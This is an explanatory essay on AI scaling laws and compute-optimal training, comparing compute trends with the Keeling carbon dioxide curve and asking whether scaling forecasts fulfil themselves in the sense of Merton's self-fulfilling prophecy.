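# AI scaling laws as self-fulfilling guides to investment

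## What a scaling law, a compute trend and the carbon dioxide record each measure

In machine learning, a scaling law is a fitted curve that relates an AI model's performance to the resources used to make it. Researchers obtain one by training many models of different sizes, measuring how well each performs, and finding the curve that passes closest to the results. The best-known scaling laws concern language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Over a very wide range, more computing power has produced better models, and researchers could estimate the improvement beforehand. AI developers therefore use the curves to plan, so a curve can influence the spending that produces its next point. The record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is a useful comparison because it has also climbed for decades, but nobody uses it to plan further increases.

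### Training, parameters, data, compute and loss

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. The function's adjustable numbers are called parameters, and most of them are weights, the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. Training sets these numbers. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and an algorithm compares the predicted probabilities with the token that came next, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. These small corrections, repeated over billions or trillions of examples, turn a random function into a useful one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, reports that pre-training, the first and most computationally intensive stage, takes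 weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The training data is the text from which the model learns, and researchers count it in tokens. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model, or the capacity to perform them. For training there is a handy approximation, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used throughout their work at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University:

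C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed in training. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and calculating the corrections to the parameters takes about four more operations. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. A machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would finish in about 33 hours.

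Loss measures a model's prediction error, so lower is better. Researchers compute it on text held back from training. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token when predicting what came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.30, and complete certainty in the right token gives zero. Scaling laws predict the average loss over all the tokens. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that had learned nothing and gave every token the same probability would have a loss of about 10.8.

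### A curve without dates

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with anything from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and looked at how the loss changed. It fell along a power law as any one of parameters, data or compute grew, provided that the other two were not holding the model back. For compute the relation has this form:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α

L is the loss, C is the training compute when used as efficiently as possible, and C₀ and α are fitted constants. In a power law, multiplying the compute by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same proportion. Here α was about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by roughly 11 percent.

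The formula gives the loss to expect from a given amount of compute. It does not include time, so it applies equally to compute bought in 2020 and in 2030, and it does not predict that anyone will buy that compute. The word "law" somewhat overstates its generality, since other data or a better training method would give a different curve. Kaplan and colleagues tied their numerical values to one dataset of web pages, and they noted that C₀ depends on how text is split into tokens and so has no fundamental meaning. They saw no sign of the curve bending at its upper end but expected it to flatten eventually, since loss cannot fall to zero.

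The compute trend, C(t), is a historical record of the compute used for leading AI models in each year t, much like a record of annual steel output. Unlike a scaling law, it cannot be found by experimenting on neural networks; someone has to find out what companies bought. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the compute OpenAI used for research and development from 2018 to 2025. It takes the company's spending from tax filings and from estimates by the research group Epoch AI, then converts dollars into operations, with some guesswork about which chips OpenAI used, at what price and how intensively. The estimates fall close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means steady exponential growth. Whether that growth continues depends on budgets, chip prices and what is for sale.

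An invented example shows how independent a scaling law and a compute trend are of each other. Suppose that one unit of compute gives a loss of 4.00 and that every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by a tenth, with methods and data unchanged. Three developers start with the same amount of compute and then buy more on different schedules.

| Year | Speeding up: compute | Loss | Slowing down: compute | Loss | Stopping: compute | Loss |
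|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.00 | 1 | 4.00 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 3.60 | 1,000 | 2.92 | 1,000 | 2.92 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2.92 | 100,000 | 2.36 | 1,000 | 2.92 |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | 2.13 | 1,000,000 | 2.13 | 1,000 | 2.92 |

Every entry in the table with a thousand units of compute has a loss of 2.92, whatever the year. All the entries fall on a single curve when loss is plotted against compute, but on three curves when it is plotted against year: one falls ever more steeply, one levels off and one is flat from the second year. The last is flat because the developer stopped buying more compute, though somebody who saw only that curve might conclude that scaling had stopped working.

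### From compute to capability

The capability trend is the improvement of AI systems over calendar time, which is what most people mean by AI progress. It needs its own measure because a lower loss is not the same as an ability to do useful work. Whitfill and colleagues used the time horizon, developed by the evaluation organisation METR. It is how long people take to do the software tasks that AI agents complete successfully half the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

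Their model of how this came about starts from the equation Y = F(A × C), where Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the quality of the methods. If a new training technique halves the compute needed for the same result, A has doubled. The growth of capability then depends on the sum of the growth rates of compute and A. In the model, A improves through experiments, which also use compute, and new ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Eventually, the growth rate of A becomes proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow in step, halving their growth rate then halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

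Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of this. Within a family of models that share their methods but differ in compute, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. In two such families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, a common slope accounted for about 91 percent of the variation, and for 95 percent after they corrected for how each model split its compute between size and data. The trend levelled off somewhat at the top, and they did not consider the result decisive because it covered only two families. They then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, to estimate when AI will complete month-long tasks half the time. The estimate was 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued.

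The most questionable assumption is that compute, not research labour, limits the discovery of better methods. If AI systems doing research could improve the methods without more compute for experiments, capability might keep rising while C(t) flattened. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model rules this out by assumption. A curve like that of Kaplan and colleagues is also an incomplete guide to the capability trend, because it covers only initial training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from refining models after that stage and from letting them use more compute while they work on a problem. Scaling laws describe how loss falls as compute grows, and the compute trend measures how much compute is used. The capability trend depends on both, and on better methods, which keep lowering the loss that a given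 amount of compute can achieve.

### The Keeling curve

The carbon dioxide record measures something much simpler, the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. Charles David Keeling, a scientist at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, started it in March 1958 at an observatory on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. The first reading was 313 parts per million (ppm), according to UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026). The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has run a parallel series since 1974. Measurements have been interrupted only a few times. Power failures stopped the analyser for weeks in its first year, and after Mauna Loa erupted in November 2022, NOAA measured from the neighbouring volcano Maunakea until the following July.

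The carbon dioxide record is in parts per million (ppm), the number of carbon dioxide molecules in every million molecules of dry air. The air has to be dry because water vapour dilutes the other gases. *How CO2 is Measured* (Tans and Thoning, 2008) gives the example of air with 413 ppm when dry, which would show only 400.6 ppm with 3 percent water vapour, although it had lost no carbon dioxide. The observatory therefore draws air from the top of a 38-metre tower, 3,400 metres above sea level, and freezes the moisture out. The air then flows through a small mirrored chamber. A laser fills the chamber with light and switches off, and the instrument times how fast the light fades. The more carbon dioxide there is to absorb the light, the faster it fades. The instrument measures a reference gas once an hour, and about every two weeks NOAA recalibrates the instrument against five gas mixtures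 of known composition.

NOAA wants to measure background air, which has mixed for days and represents a very large region. Miles of bare lava surround the observatory, but by day warm air still flows up the slope from the forests below, where plants have removed some of the carbon dioxide. NOAA excludes the hours when this is likely, as well as hours when the readings fluctuate. In 2014 it kept 38 percent of all hours. Scripps provides a strong external check because it uses different instruments, its own calibration scale and its own rules for choosing background air. From 1974 to 2019 the two institutions' monthly figures differed by 0.07 ppm on average. Tans and Thoning estimate the general accuracy at better than 0.2 ppm, which is very small compared with the rise of more than 100 ppm since 1958.

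NOAA's *Trends in CO2, CH4, N2O, SF6* gives an average of 429.12 ppm for July 2026, against 427.87 ppm in July 2025. NOAA's figure for October 2026 was 426.69 ppm, which EcoPortal's *La NOAA registra un récord en el ritmo de crecimiento del CO₂* (2026) reports as 1.82 ppm above the previous October. The drop between July and October is seasonal, because northern plants take up carbon dioxide as they grow in summer and release it as they decay. The level peaks each May and is lowest in autumn, so measuring the underlying rise requires comparing the same month in different years.

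That rise comes mainly from burning coal, oil and gas, but no one burns them to raise the reading. Keeling, in *The Influence of Mauna Loa Observatory on the Development of Atmospheric CO2 Research*, written in 1978, called it an "inadvertent influence by man on his environment". Emitters today know about it, so "inadvertent" may no longer be the right word, but the carbon dioxide is still a by-product. A power company that could generate the same electricity without it would have just as much to sell. No single emitter could steer the curve, either. By 1962 the Mauna Loa data had shown that only about half of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels stays in the air, and the share that oceans and plants absorb varies with the weather. The Met Office's *Strong El Niño drives 2027 CO₂ rise towards record levels* (2026) forecasts an unusually large rise for 2027, partly because El Niño, a periodic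 warming of the tropical Pacific, weakens that absorption.

The Met Office's *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2026* put the year's average at 429.4 ppm, give or take 0.6. Oil companies don't treat forecasts of this sort as targets to meet. Governments do act on the carbon dioxide record, using it as a benchmark for climate policy, but they are trying to bring concentrations below the trend.

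### The question

An AI developer, by contrast, chooses its own compute, can consult L(C) before choosing, and wants the lower loss that results. Its spending cannot make the scaling law itself true. If a company bought a thousand times more compute and the loss did not fall, the law would have failed. But if developers buy more compute because they trust the law, that trust partly causes the next point on the compute trend and on the capability trend that depends on it. Chip makers may have similarly helped to fulfil Moore's law, the prediction of regular doublings in the number of components on a chip, by planning around it.

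The continuation of such a trend may be weaker as independent evidence of risk, which adds support because it comes from a different source than what people already believed. It may also be stronger evidence of deliberate acceleration, in which developers knowingly make AI progress faster than it would otherwise have been, even though they could have chosen a slower course.

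## How a scaling law tells a developer what to build next

A developer about to train a large model usually knows its compute budget, because it knows how many chips it can use and for how long. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) notes that the largest models are usually too expensive to train more than once, so the developer has to settle the design in advance. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (C ≈ 6 × N × D). On a fixed budget, doubling the size of the model therefore halves the amount of text it can be trained on, so the developer has to choose between a larger model and more training text.

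### From small runs to a fitted curve

Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind chose nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ operations. For each budget, they trained models of many sizes, giving every model as many tokens as the budget allowed. When they plotted final loss against model size, the results for each budget formed a valley. Loss was higher for smaller models, which had too few parameters to make good use of the text, and for larger models, which used up the compute after too little text. The model size with the lowest loss, at the bottom of the valley, is the compute-optimal size for that budget.

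The nine lowest points lay close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, so the best model size grows as a power of compute, N ∝ C^a. The best amount of data grows as D ∝ C^b, and a and b add up to one because compute is proportional to N times D. Hoffmann and colleagues then extended the line to 5.76 × 10²³ operations, which was the compute budget of DeepMind's language model Gopher and about 190 times the largest budget in this experiment.

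Tracing the valley requires training some models that nobody would want to use. Marin, an AI lab that works in the open, describes one in *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*. The model has 6.7 billion parameters but was trained on only 7 billion tokens of text. A compute-optimal model with the same budget would have about 1.6 billion parameters.

Developers find other settings in the same way. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek chose its learning rate, which controls how far each correction moves the parameters, and its batch size, the number of tokens the model processes between corrections. DeepSeek tried many combinations in training runs of 10¹⁷ to 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, kept those with nearly the lowest loss, and fitted power laws to them. Larger runs needed smaller learning rates and larger batches. A wide range of settings worked almost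 equally well, so the fit only had to be roughly right.

The small runs also show what loss to expect. With the exponent of about 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found, halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys later work and finds an exponent near 0.05 in almost every study that fitted a simple power law. Many researchers now add a constant, because nobody can predict text perfectly:

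L(C) = E + k / C^γ

E is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute the developer used. With the constants from Hoffmann and colleagues, γ is about 0.154, so using ten times as much compute removes about 30 percent of the loss above E. The two formulas can look alike over a limited range, but only the second levels off.

### Two rules for a tenfold budget

A developer can use the loss curve and the exponents a and b to decide how to divide a compute budget between model size and data, and to predict the resulting loss. Kaplan and colleagues put a at 0.73 and b at 0.27. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute makes its model 10^0.73, or about 5.4, times as large and uses 10^0.27, or about 1.9, times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. If a is taken as one half, the same increase in compute makes both the model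 and the dataset √10, or about 3.2, times as large.

A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens makes a fair starting point for comparing the rules, because they nearly agree there. For a budget of roughly this size, Kaplan and colleagues put the optimum at about 1.3 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens. The losses in the table come from a formula that Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, fitted to data from Hoffmann and colleagues:

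L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

| Compute (operations) | Rule | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²⁰ | Starting point | 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 | 2.53 |
| 1.2 × 10²¹ | 2020 rule | 5.4 billion | 37 billion | 7 | 2.30 |
| 1.2 × 10²¹ | 2022 rule | 3.2 billion | 63 billion | 20 | 2.29 |
| 1.2 × 10²³ | 2020 rule | 155 billion | 129 billion | 0.8 | 2.06 |
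| 1.2 × 10²³ | 2022 rule | 32 billion | 632 billion | 20 | 2.03 |

After one tenfold step, the designs differ a lot but the losses differ by only 0.01. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that random variation between otherwise identical runs was about 0.02, so a developer working at this scale could easily have missed the difference. After three tenfold steps, the gap is about 0.03. Extra compute reduces loss so slowly at this point that a model built by the 2022 rule could match the other one with less than half the compute.

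Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the learning rate. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, and a model reaches its best loss when this schedule ends at about the same time as training. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule length for all their models, so the losses they measured partway through a long schedule were worse than those of short runs with schedules of matching length. This distorted their comparison between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues also used smaller models, many with fewer than 100 million parameters, and the line relating compute to the best model size bends slightly at larger scales.

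The 2020 paper already contained a warning. Its rule increased data so slowly that the loss predicted by the compute curve would eventually fall below what the data curve allowed. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the curves would cross at about 8.6 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and expected their laws to break down there or earlier. They considered this point many orders of magnitude away, but Megatron-Turing 530B, a model that Microsoft and Nvidia presented less than two years after the paper, used about that much compute.

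### The correction to the 2022 fit

The third method that Hoffmann and colleagues used was to fit one formula to all their results, with separate terms for model size and data:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

For a fixed budget, loss is lowest when a one percent increase in either N or D would reduce it by the same amount. If α and β are equal, this means (D/N)^α = B/A, so the best number of tokens per parameter is the same for every budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculates that with exponents near 0.35, a ratio of 20 requires B to be about 2.85 times A. The well-known ratio of 20 therefore depends on measured constants. Besiroglu and colleagues cite research in which higher-quality data lowered the best ratio.

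If β is smaller than α, data has to grow faster than the model. The published fit had α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which led to a recommendation of about 70 tokens per parameter at DeepMind's scale, although DeepMind had used 20. To find the cause, Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart. They found that the optimisation program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up, and one of the DeepMind paper's lead authors confirmed this. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published formula even less accurate. The reported uncertainty was also far too small. Uncertainty that low would have required about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind probably had fewer than 500.

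The new fit gives exponents of 0.51 for parameters and 0.49 for data, and a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. For Gopher's budget, that means a model with about 72 billion parameters trained on 1.3 trillion tokens. The correction brought the one faulty method into line with the other two. The mistake would have been expensive for a developer that relied on that method alone, since the earlier ratio of 70 tokens per parameter implies a model only about half as large for the same money.

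### What developers built before and after 2022

The change of rule was a natural experiment, because the published advice on how to divide a budget changed in March 2022 while the designs a given budget could produce stayed the same. If developers were using scaling laws as instructions, their designs should have shifted in the direction of the new advice. The first three models below came before the change, and the last three came after Chinchilla, the model DeepMind built to test its new rule.

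| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing 530B | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Largest Delphi model | 25 billion | 600 billion | 24 |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 3,700 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 36 trillion | 9,000 |

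The early models roughly fit the 2020 rule, since developers put nearly all their extra compute into size, but they did not follow it closely. For GPT-3's budget, the constants in the 2020 paper give a model of roughly 300 to 500 billion parameters, so OpenAI built a smaller model than its own researchers' formula implied. Megatron-Turing used about 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3. Under the 2020 rule, that increase implied about 2.1 times the parameters and 1.3 times the data, but Microsoft and Nvidia tripled the parameters and used a tenth less data. A simpler explanation for the amount of data is that developers copied GPT-3, whose 300 billion tokens had become customary. Hoffmann and colleagues mention both the rule and this custom as influences.

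Chinchilla is the clearest evidence that a fitted curve changed a model's design. DeepMind followed the fit and made the model four times smaller than Gopher, then trained it on more than four times as many tokens, with the same compute budget and a similar mixture of text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60 percent. Professional forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4 percent by June 2023.

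Later developers also moved towards more data, eventually training on far more than Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes such models as deliberately overtrained, meaning their developers gave up some performance per unit of training compute to get a smaller model. The bottom rows of the table exaggerate the change somewhat because both models are small, but a model of Chinchilla's size trained on 36 trillion tokens would still have more than 500 tokens per parameter.

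The experiment has no control group, and data are missing for some of the most important models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withholds the model's size, data and compute, citing competition and safety, so readers cannot calculate the ratio of training tokens to parameters from it. The parameter count has also become ambiguous, because mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes a model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active at a time. Its compute implies about a trillion training tokens, which is 65 per active parameter or 8 per total parameter.

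### The cost of running the model

The 2022 rule minimises loss for a given amount of training compute, but a developer also has to run the model after training it. Processing one token takes about 2N operations. If users put T tokens through the model over its lifetime, the total is:

C_total ≈ 6 × N × D + 2 × N × T

The compute-optimal calculation includes only the first term. When T is large, it is better to make N smaller and compensate with more training data.

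According to the formula from Besiroglu and colleagues, a model with 35 billion parameters would match Chinchilla's loss after training on about 3.6 trillion tokens, or 104 per parameter. Training it would take 30 percent more compute than training Chinchilla, but running it would take half as much per token. The smaller model would use less compute overall after processing about 2.5 trillion tokens in use. A company with a popular chatbot might expect to process far more than that, but a laboratory training a model for one experiment would do better with the compute-optimal design.

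When Hugging Face designed SmolLM3, it first chose a size of three billion parameters, large enough to be useful and small enough to run quickly on local machines. It then secured 384 Nvidia H100 chips for about a month and calculated that they could process 11 trillion tokens. With the same compute, the 2022 rule would have recommended training a model of about 41 billion parameters on 0.8 trillion tokens. Hugging Face says that overtraining like this is now standard practice, though it still uses scaling laws to design experiments and to check whether a model of a given size can reach a target.

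Before 2022, Kaplan and colleagues had already calculated that a model with 0.6 times the optimal number of parameters needed only about 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss, and they noted that a smaller model made sense when running costs mattered. Developers had less reason to follow this advice before chatbots had hundreds of millions of users. The natural experiment therefore suggests that the 2022 rule helped end the race for ever more parameters, but that developers then chose their ratios of training data to parameters based on how they expected to use their models.

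### Forecasting GPT-4

OpenAI relied on scaling laws for GPT-4 because tuning such a large model by trial and error was not feasible. It trained smaller models by the same methods, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a power law with an added constant to their losses. OpenAI used this fit to predict GPT-4's final loss very accurately, shortly after the main run began and without using any of its results.

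The test text was OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data, so the model could not get a low loss by memorising it. In *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on an OpenAI podcast, a staff member says that the internal codebase was still the company's best test of this kind two years later.

OpenAI also tried to forecast something closer to a useful skill, the share of short programming problems that GPT-4 would solve. It used models with at most a thousandth of the compute and fitted this relation:

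−average of log(pass rate) = α / C^k

Here α and k are positive constants, and the left side falls towards zero as the model solves more problems. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. It reported that its forecast was very accurate for one group and nearly as accurate for the rest, except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. On some other tasks, results from smaller models were misleading. In one test of reasoning about past decisions, performance fell as models grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

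Forecasting individual skills is still harder than forecasting loss, because two models with the same average loss can be good at different things. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied 66 tasks on which some models improved steadily with scale, some levelled off and some got worse. The usual method converts average loss into a score with an S-shaped curve, and its average error was 3.56 percentage points even when they supplied the true loss. A neural network that also used the losses on individual tokens reduced the error to 1.99 points.

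OpenAI published its forecast after it had succeeded, so readers cannot know whether other forecasts failed. Marin addresses this by announcing its forecasts before the runs. It predicted the final loss of the largest Delphi model to within 0.2 percent, from experiments that used 300 times less compute than the full run. Liang reports that Marin later forecast a loss of 2.252 for its mixture-of-experts model and that the finished model did slightly better. Marin's runs are much smaller than those of the leading companies, but outsiders can check its forecasts against the results.

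The curve even influenced OpenAI's product names. A speaker in the podcast *GPT 4.5* explains that each whole number in the GPT series stood for roughly a hundredfold increase, so GPT-4.5 was a tenfold step. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the journalist Kantrowitz that the model was the point at the "next order of magnitude" and proof that scaling could continue. According to the podcast, however, OpenAI had mainly lacked compute up to GPT-4 but had begun to run short of data in some areas with GPT-4.5. The 2022 rule calls for about 3.2 times more text with every tenfold increase in compute, and the experiments behind it never used the same text twice, so they offer little guidance for a developer that has run out of new text. GPT-4.5 was also expensive to run, and OpenAI charged 10 to 15 times as much per token for it as for GPT-4o.

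### Runs that miss the curve

Large training runs often go wrong, and a forecast gives engineers something to compare a run with while it is in progress. When Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, the loss fell smoothly for the first two days. But after about a trillion tokens, the model was doing worse on benchmarks than its predecessor had at the same stage, despite having almost twice as many parameters. The engineers suspected the code that divided the model between two chips, so they trained a smaller model with and without it. The divided version had a higher loss. Both chips had been using the same random seed, so the two halves of the model started with related values instead of independent ones. Hugging Face fixed the bug within a day of noticing the problem and restarted the run, discarding about a trillion tokens of training.

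Marin had a more visible problem with a model of 32 billion parameters. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that persistent spikes appeared in the loss after about 70,000 training steps. Marin recalls in its notes that some outsiders thought the run was doomed, while others said spikes were harmless if the model recovered quickly. The team first tried restarts and different optimisation methods, but later discarded these attempts, returned to step 80,000 and switched to a design with QK-Norm. This rescales some of the numbers the model uses to decide which earlier tokens are relevant, so that they cannot grow out of control. The loss returned to its expected path within about 10 billion tokens, and the model then trained on more than two trillion more.

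The GPT-4.5 podcast describes a similar rescue, though it apparently improved training speed rather than loss. Fixing several faults during the run gave a "big performance boost", and the estimated time to completion fell from about two years to something manageable. The staff also said the curves looked alarming about half the time but turned out to be fine.

Engineers repair or restart runs that fall short, so the finished models on a scaling plot are a selected group. OpenAI makes the same selection when it describes the law in terms of the loss of "properly-trained" models. If developers blamed every disappointing result on bad training, no result could count against the law. Hugging Face and Marin had evidence for blaming training, because Hugging Face reproduced its fault in a separate experiment and Marin's loss recovered when the team changed the design. Repairs also cannot lower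 a model's loss beyond what its size and data allow.

### Reinforcement learning and compute at answer time

These rules concern pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, a model attempts problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more probable. The main measure is often the success rate, which cannot go above 100 percent, so a simple power law eventually fails. Since 2025, researchers have fitted S-shaped curves, of which this is a simple version:

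R(C) = A / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R is the success rate after using C units of compute for reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling, or the highest rate the method can reach, M is the compute needed to get halfway there, and B determines how steep the curve is. The ceiling depends on the method and the problems, so the method that looks best in a small test may not be the best one to scale up. Suppose one method has a ceiling of 60 percent and gets halfway there with one unit of compute, while another has a ceiling of 70 percent but needs three units to get halfway. With B equal to one, the first method's success rate after one unit is 30 percent and the second's is 17.5 percent. They are almost level after ten units, and after a hundred the second reaches 68 percent and the first 59 percent. A developer has to test both for long enough to estimate their ceilings.

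Developers can also spend more compute when a model answers a question, by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem, the probability of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 10 percent, ten attempts produce at least one success 65 percent of the time, and a hundred almost always do. When p is 0.1 percent, a hundred attempts produce one less than 10 percent of the time.

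When a benchmark's problems vary widely in difficulty, repeated attempts soon solve the easy ones and leave the hard ones. The negative logarithm of the average success rate then falls roughly as a power of k, the number of attempts per problem, much as it fell with training compute in OpenAI's programming forecast. Attempts to get around a model's safeguards show a similar pattern, so attackers also benefit from trying repeatedly. Ordinary users benefit from extra attempts only if something can identify the correct answer, such as a test for a computer program or a checker for a mathematical proof.

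A developer pays for training once but pays for answer-time compute with every question. Making ten attempts at each question multiplies the answer-time term of the lifetime calculation by ten. In the Chinchilla example, the smaller model would then become cheaper after a tenth as many questions, which gives developers another reason to train small models on a lot of text.

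## What makes a prediction self-fulfilling

A developer that sets its budget by a scaling law is acting on a prediction, and people who act on a prediction sometimes help to make it come true. The sociologist Robert K. Merton explained this in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) with a parable about a bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is solvent and well run, until a rumour spreads that it cannot pay its debts. Depositors who believe the rumour queue to withdraw their savings, which alarms others into joining them. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once, so this one fails within two days.

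Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to behave in a new way, which then makes the belief true. The outcome has to depend on the belief. In Merton's example, a bank that would have survived for many years closes because of a rumour that it is insolvent. People who spread the rumour can then cite the closure as proof that they were right all along. Merton thought this happened only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit.

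His main subject was racial discrimination. American trade unions kept Black workers out on the grounds that these workers broke strikes. With few other jobs open to them, thousands took jobs with employers whose staff were on strike, which seemed to confirm the charge. In industries where unions later admitted them, Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared. The change of policy showed what would have happened if the unions had never acted on their belief, which people rarely get to see.

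### The counterfactual test

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, turns Merton's idea into an explicit test of whether the outcome would change if the belief were different and everything else were left as it was. Suppose a teacher thinks a pupil is gifted and sets harder work, and the pupil does well. The belief helped to produce the result if the pupil would have done worse with a teacher who expected little, but if the pupil would have done just as well, the teacher had merely recognised a talent. By the same test, a scaling curve is at least partly self-fulfilling if the results it predicts would have been different had nobody drawn it.

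To tell whether a charted prediction fulfilled itself, we have to ask what would have happened if people had not believed it. Hiding the chart makes no difference if people would reach the same conclusion without it. The belief must also be the real reason for the behaviour. Merton argued that white Americans gave Black children poor schools because they thought the children were less intelligent, and that poor schooling then produced poor results. Biggs suspects that this belief was mostly an excuse for hatred and fear, in which case correcting it would not have improved the schools. A company could likewise cite a growth curve to justify spending it had already decided on for other reasons.

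Merton's requirement that the belief be false at the start is hard to apply to predictions about the future. In 2020, for instance, nothing had yet settled how much compute AI developers would buy in 2026, so a forecast of their purchases was neither clearly false nor clearly true. Biggs therefore also allows arbitrary beliefs, meaning that a different belief would have created a different reality. A prediction can then be more or less self-fulfilling, depending on how much of the outcome would have been missing without it. A prediction may also affect only when something happens. If a bank with bad loans would have closed next year anyway, a rumour that closes it this week has changed only the date. For a curve plotted against time, though, reaching a level sooner makes the curve higher.

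Experiments show that beliefs can influence an outcome without fully determining it. Biggs describes studies in which researchers picked pupils at random and told their teachers that these children had unusual potential. Under the most favourable conditions, 63 percent of them later scored above the median of the other pupils on an IQ test, compared with the 50 percent expected if there were no effect. In another experiment, visitors to a music website could see how often others had downloaded each song. When the researchers secretly reversed the ranking, the least popular songs gained listeners and the most popular ones lost them. But the very best songs gradually climbed back, because people also responded to the music.

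### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Predictions can also be self-defeating, and Merton called such a prediction a "suicidal prophecy". Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a traffic service that predicts a clear road, so drivers switch to it and fill it up. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that such reactions made economic forecasting impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described.

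Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that a forecaster can in principle allow for the reaction. Let P be the published prediction and R(P) the outcome that follows once people have reacted to it. The prediction is correct if it is a fixed point, a value for which R(P) = P. Suppose that developers would buy 40 units of compute if nobody published a forecast, and that every two units in a published forecast lead them to buy one more. The correct forecast is then 80:

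R(80) = 40 + 0.5 × 80 = 80

A forecaster who expected 40 purchases and kept quiet would also be right, but publishing that number would raise purchases to 60. The forecast of 80 is accurate, but half of those purchases would not have happened without it. For the traffic service, if 90 cars would use a road without a forecast, and every two cars in the forecast keep one driver away, the correct forecast is 60, since 90 − 0.5 × 60 = 60. That forecast is also accurate, but it reduces traffic by a third. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether a forecast influenced the outcome, or in which direction.

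A fixed point exists whenever the outcome lies within known limits and R is continuous, meaning that a slightly different forecast never makes the outcome jump. If both P and R(P) lie between 0 and 100, the outcome cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 100, so the two must be equal somewhere in that range. Finding that value is much harder. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the forecaster has to know the whole function R, including how far people will believe the forecast. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that in a model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

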